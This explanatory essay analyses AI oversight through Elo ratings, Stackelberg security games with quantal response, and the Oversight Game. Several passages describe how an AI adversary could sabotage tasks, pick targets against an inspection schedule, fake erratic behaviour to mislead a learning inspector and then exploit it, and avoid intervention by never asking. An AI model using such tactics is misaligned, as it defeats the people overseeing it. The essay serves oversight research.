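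The multiplication assumes that the steps fail independently, but Guards with a common ancestor may share blind spots. A bigger gap in the argument is that winning a game doesn't make the loser trustworthy. Villagers only have to vote out the killer, but nested oversight needs the model it catches to become the next honest Guard. That requires a training method, such as debate with a reliable reward, and the ratings don't measure whether the training works.

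### How far to trust the fit

The 14 models in the study had Arena ratings between 1103 and 1377, a range of only 274 points, so predictions for a 400-point gap are extrapolations. The researchers' summary, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, extrapolates further and puts success near zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points. For these predictions, they extended the fitted lines without an upper plateau, although their Nim test showed one. Eleven of the 14 models came from Google or Meta, so the results may partly reflect traits of two model families. All the models were prompted to play deceptive roles, and none had been trained to win.

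The ability scale is doubtful too, because Arena votes measure which answer people prefer. Arena rates Claude Fable 5 at 1506 and IBM's small Granite 4.1 8B at 1306. The Elo formula implies that people would prefer the small model's answer about a quarter of the time. That rate is believable for everyday chat, but it is weak evidence of which model would find a flaw in a 4,000-line code change.

The scale also seems to compress differences among the top models. In late November 2026, the highest rating was 1527, and Claude Fable 5.2 entered the ranking at 1503, level with the older Claude Opus 4.6, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). The leading model was only 150 points above the best one in the 2025 study, though ratings from different dates are only roughly comparable. A model 400 points below the leader would have had about the same rating as the original Gemini Pro from 2023. If a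 developer uses last year's best model to oversee this year's, the gap in their Arena ratings may be small even when the difference in relevant skills is large.

A single rating per role also can't represent every pattern of wins. In rock-paper-scissors, three players who always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively get equal ratings, so Elo predicts even odds in games whose outcomes are certain. The same problem could arise when a judge who is good at checking arithmetic but poor at checking quotations faces different liars. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that near-copies of a player can distort everyone's ratings. Elo also requires rating gaps to add up, so if Alice beats Bob 91 percent of the time and Bob beats Carol equally often, Alice has to beat Carol 99 percent of the time. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) shows that when real results break this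 rule, Elo can put players in the wrong order even if a consistent order exists.

### One inspection for two tasks

Elo ratings predict who will win, but they don't show how an overseer should play. Security games address that question with a Stackelberg model, in which a defender with too few guards to cover every target commits to a random schedule, and an attacker who knows the probabilities then chooses a target. Airport security was an early application.

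Suppose an AI system does one task on a company's billing software and another on its website, and an inspector has time to check only one. The system can sabotage either task. If the inspector misses the sabotage, the system gains 2 for the billing software or 1 for the website, and the inspector loses the same amount. If the inspector catches it, the system loses 1 and the inspector loses nothing.

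If the inspector checks billing with probability *x*, the adversary's expected payoffs are

billing: 2(1 − *x*) − *x* = 2 − 3*x*

website: *x* − (1 − *x*) = 2*x* − 1.

The two are equal at *x* = 0.6. Below that, a perfectly rational adversary attacks billing, and the inspector's expected loss is 2(1 − *x*), which is more than 0.8. Above it, the adversary attacks the website, and the expected loss is *x*. The inspector's best plan is therefore to check billing 60 percent of the time, or slightly more, for an expected loss of 0.6. If the adversary instead picks a task at random, the expected loss is 1 − *x*/2, and the best plan is to check billing every time.

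Quantal response covers the cases in between. The adversary chooses option *i*, with expected payoff *U*ᵢ, with probability

*q*ᵢ = e^(λ*U*ᵢ) / Σ e^(λ*U*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the options. The rationality parameter λ is 0 for a random adversary and grows without limit as the adversary approaches perfect play. Better options are always more likely, and expensive mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Unlike the machine games of Halpern and Pass, the model puts no price on computation and simply describes the mistakes that result.

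| λ | Best coverage of billing | Inspector's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random) | 100% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 77% | 0.65 |
| 1 | 70% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.67 |
| 5 | 65% | 0.66 |
| 20 | 63% | 0.63 |
| Perfect | 60% | 0.60 |

A moderately rational adversary does the most damage, because it is good enough to do harm but too erratic for the inspector to steer. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, found the same pattern in a simulated computer network defended with decoys.

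Their work also explains a weakness in the plan designed for a perfect adversary. At exactly 60 percent coverage, both tasks are equally attractive, and the usual theory assumes that the adversary breaks the tie in the inspector's favour by attacking the website. A quantal adversary splits evenly between tied options at every finite λ, so the inspector loses 0.7 instead of 0.6. Slightly more coverage hardly helps, because the adversary responds reliably only once the difference in payoffs is on the order of 1/λ.

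### Tests against people

Researchers have tested these models with an online game in which three guards protect eight gates. Players see the rewards, the penalties and the probability that each gate has a guard, then choose one gate to attack. Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues found in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games* that planning for human errors, for example by using quantal response, worked better than the leading earlier method.

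Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, then tried a rule that limits the defender's loss from an attacker's mistake to a fixed multiple of the attacker's own loss, without predicting the mistakes. Across 100 sets of payoffs, this rule did significantly better than quantal response in 42 and worse in six. Quantal response's predictions differed significantly from people's real choices in 83 of the sets. The researchers refitted λ for 15 of the sets where quantal response had done worse and got values from 0.01 to 1.39, but the predictions still failed in all 15.

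Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the attacker's random choice but replaced the expected payoff with a weighted sum of the coverage, the reward and the penalty, such as a person following a rule of thumb might use. The new model did better in experiments with 547 people and 11,102 games. Against online workers, it significantly outperformed the robust rule in 13 of 22 sets of payoffs and did worse in one.

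The experiments also included 27 current and former members of an elite Israeli intelligence unit. Against these experts, the new model's plan did better than a plan designed for perfectly rational attackers in all 22 cases, and the difference was statistically significant in 19. Its advantage over the robust rule was smaller than it had been against the online workers, with six wins and three losses. In the original quantal response model, λ was 0.77 for the online workers and 0.91 for the experts. At 0.91, an attacker chooses an option worth one more point about 2.5 times as often as the alternative, so even the experts were far from perfectly rational.

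These results support planning for mistakes, but they don't show that λ is a stable trait that an inspector can measure once. λ changed with the payoffs in the study by Pita and colleagues, and Nguyen and colleagues had to refit their weights to get the full benefit when they moved to a game with 24 gates. All the attackers were people, so an AI system's mistakes may follow a different pattern.

### When the adversary improves after the fit

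Suppose the adversary acts at random, so the inspector fits λ = 0, always checks billing and expects to lose 0.5 per round. If a later version of the system is perfectly rational, it always sabotages the website and the loss doubles to 1. If the inspector had instead fitted λ = 0.5 and checked billing 77 percent of the time, the expected loss would rise from 0.65 to 0.77 when the adversary became perfectly rational.

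With coverage of two thirds, the inspector loses two thirds on average whichever task the adversary sabotages, so the expected loss does not depend on how rational the adversary is. The inspector loses at most 0.17 more than with a plan that fits the adversary exactly, and 0.07 more when the adversary is perfect. This small extra loss is worth accepting for an AI system that improves with every round of training, because the inspector does not have to predict its next λ.

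The inspector could instead refit λ, but the data may be uninformative. At 60 percent coverage, the model predicts an even split between the tasks for every value of λ, so the inspector learns nothing about λ, however long the game lasts, unless it changes the schedule.

A capable adversary can also fake a low λ. At 70 percent coverage, it earns 0.4 per round by always attacking the website and 0.15 by choosing at random, so it gives up 25 points if it acts at random for 100 rounds. If the inspector then switches to checking only billing, the adversary earns 1 per round instead of the 0.2 it would get from an inspector who knew it was rational, and it makes up the loss in 32 rounds. Nguyen and Yadav (2022) study this kind of deception, in which an attacker consistently imitates a chosen value of λ to mislead a defender who learns from its behaviour.

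Wrong estimates of λ did less damage in simulations by Rahman and colleagues. They paired six assumed values of λ with six true values, from 0.5 to 50, in four versions of their network. Planning for quantal response beat planning for a perfect attacker in all 144 combinations. But their payoffs run to tens of points, so even an attacker with λ = 0.5 is fairly careful, picking an option worth ten more points about 150 times as often as the alternative. The simulations therefore don't cover the jump from nearly random to nearly perfect play that does so much damage in the two-task example. Their plan also lost slightly to attackers who usually or always made one definite best choice.

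### The same curve with different limits

For two options, quantal response has the same logistic form as Elo:

*q*₁ = 1/(1 + e^(−λ(*U*₁ − *U*₂))).

A value of 1 for λ(*U*₁ − *U*₂) corresponds to about 174 Elo points. But an Elo gap predicts which of two players will win, while the quantal response gap predicts which of two options a single player will choose.

The models therefore make different predictions about very strong adversaries. In the Elo model, the overseer's chance of winning falls towards zero as the opponent's rating rises. In the security game, the adversary only approaches its best response as λ rises, and a good inspection plan limits the damage that response can do. In the two-task example, the inspector can always keep its loss to two thirds or less.

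This limit assumes that an inspector who looks at the right task always detects the sabotage. If a stronger system can also hide its sabotage from an inspector who looks there, greater ability changes the payoffs as well as λ, and the inspector's loss can rise. Elo ratings combine both effects in one number, so an inspector would need to measure separately how well the adversary chooses its target and how well it hides the sabotage.

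### When the human and the AI share an interest

Oversight can also fail when nobody is trying to defeat it, for example because an AI system acts alone when it should have asked. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models this as a coordination problem. At each step, a fixed, pretrained policy proposes an action. The AI chooses whether to "play" or "ask", and the human simultaneously chooses whether to "trust" or "oversee". The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the human oversees. In the other three cases, the proposed action goes ahead.

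Their main theorem applies to Markov potential games. In such a game, whenever one player changes policy, that player's expected value changes by exactly as much as Φ, a function of both players' policies. The human's value equals Φ plus a term that depends only on the AI's policy. The theorem also assumes that this extra term doesn't fall when the AI plays instead of asking, so the human gets no separate benefit from being asked. If playing in some situation is at least as good for the AI as asking, then switching from asking to playing there doesn't lower Φ, so it doesn't lower the human's value either.

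The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give both players the same reward. Overman and Bayati subtract from that reward a large penalty for unsafe actions and small penalties for asking and overseeing. They prove that if any safe pair of policies exists, the safe pair with the least oversight is stable, meaning that neither player, acting alone, can reduce the small penalties without making the pair unsafe.

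In their first test, a policy had learned to cross a grid before the researchers put lava on its route. The penalty was 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. The overseer could recognise lava but didn't know the way, so it replaced dangerous moves with random safe ones. Violations fell from about 15 percent to zero, and the players asked and oversaw about 28 percent of the time. In a second test, two 30-billion-parameter language models learned the two roles in 144 simulated office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. The models learned to coordinate at the risky steps, but no real person took part.

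The theorem guarantees that a safe equilibrium exists, but not that the players will reach it. If the human always trusts, asking only lowers the AI's payoff, and if the AI always plays, overseeing only lowers the human's. "Play" and "trust" everywhere is therefore also an equilibrium, even on a path through lava. With a penalty of 50, this equilibrium is fragile, because asking becomes the AI's better choice once the human oversees more than one time in 500. With a penalty of only 0.2, the human would have to oversee more than half the time.

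The guarantee also weakens quickly if the players' interests differ. Suppose each player's reward includes a private part of at most κ per step. When the AI gains by playing instead of asking, the human can lose up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.125, which is little more than the penalty for asking one question, the human can lose up to 50, the same as the penalty for entering the lava once.

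Overman and Bayati designed the model for accidental loss of control and deliberately gave the human no way to intervene when the AI plays instead of asking. The saboteur in the inspection example would therefore avoid intervention by never asking.
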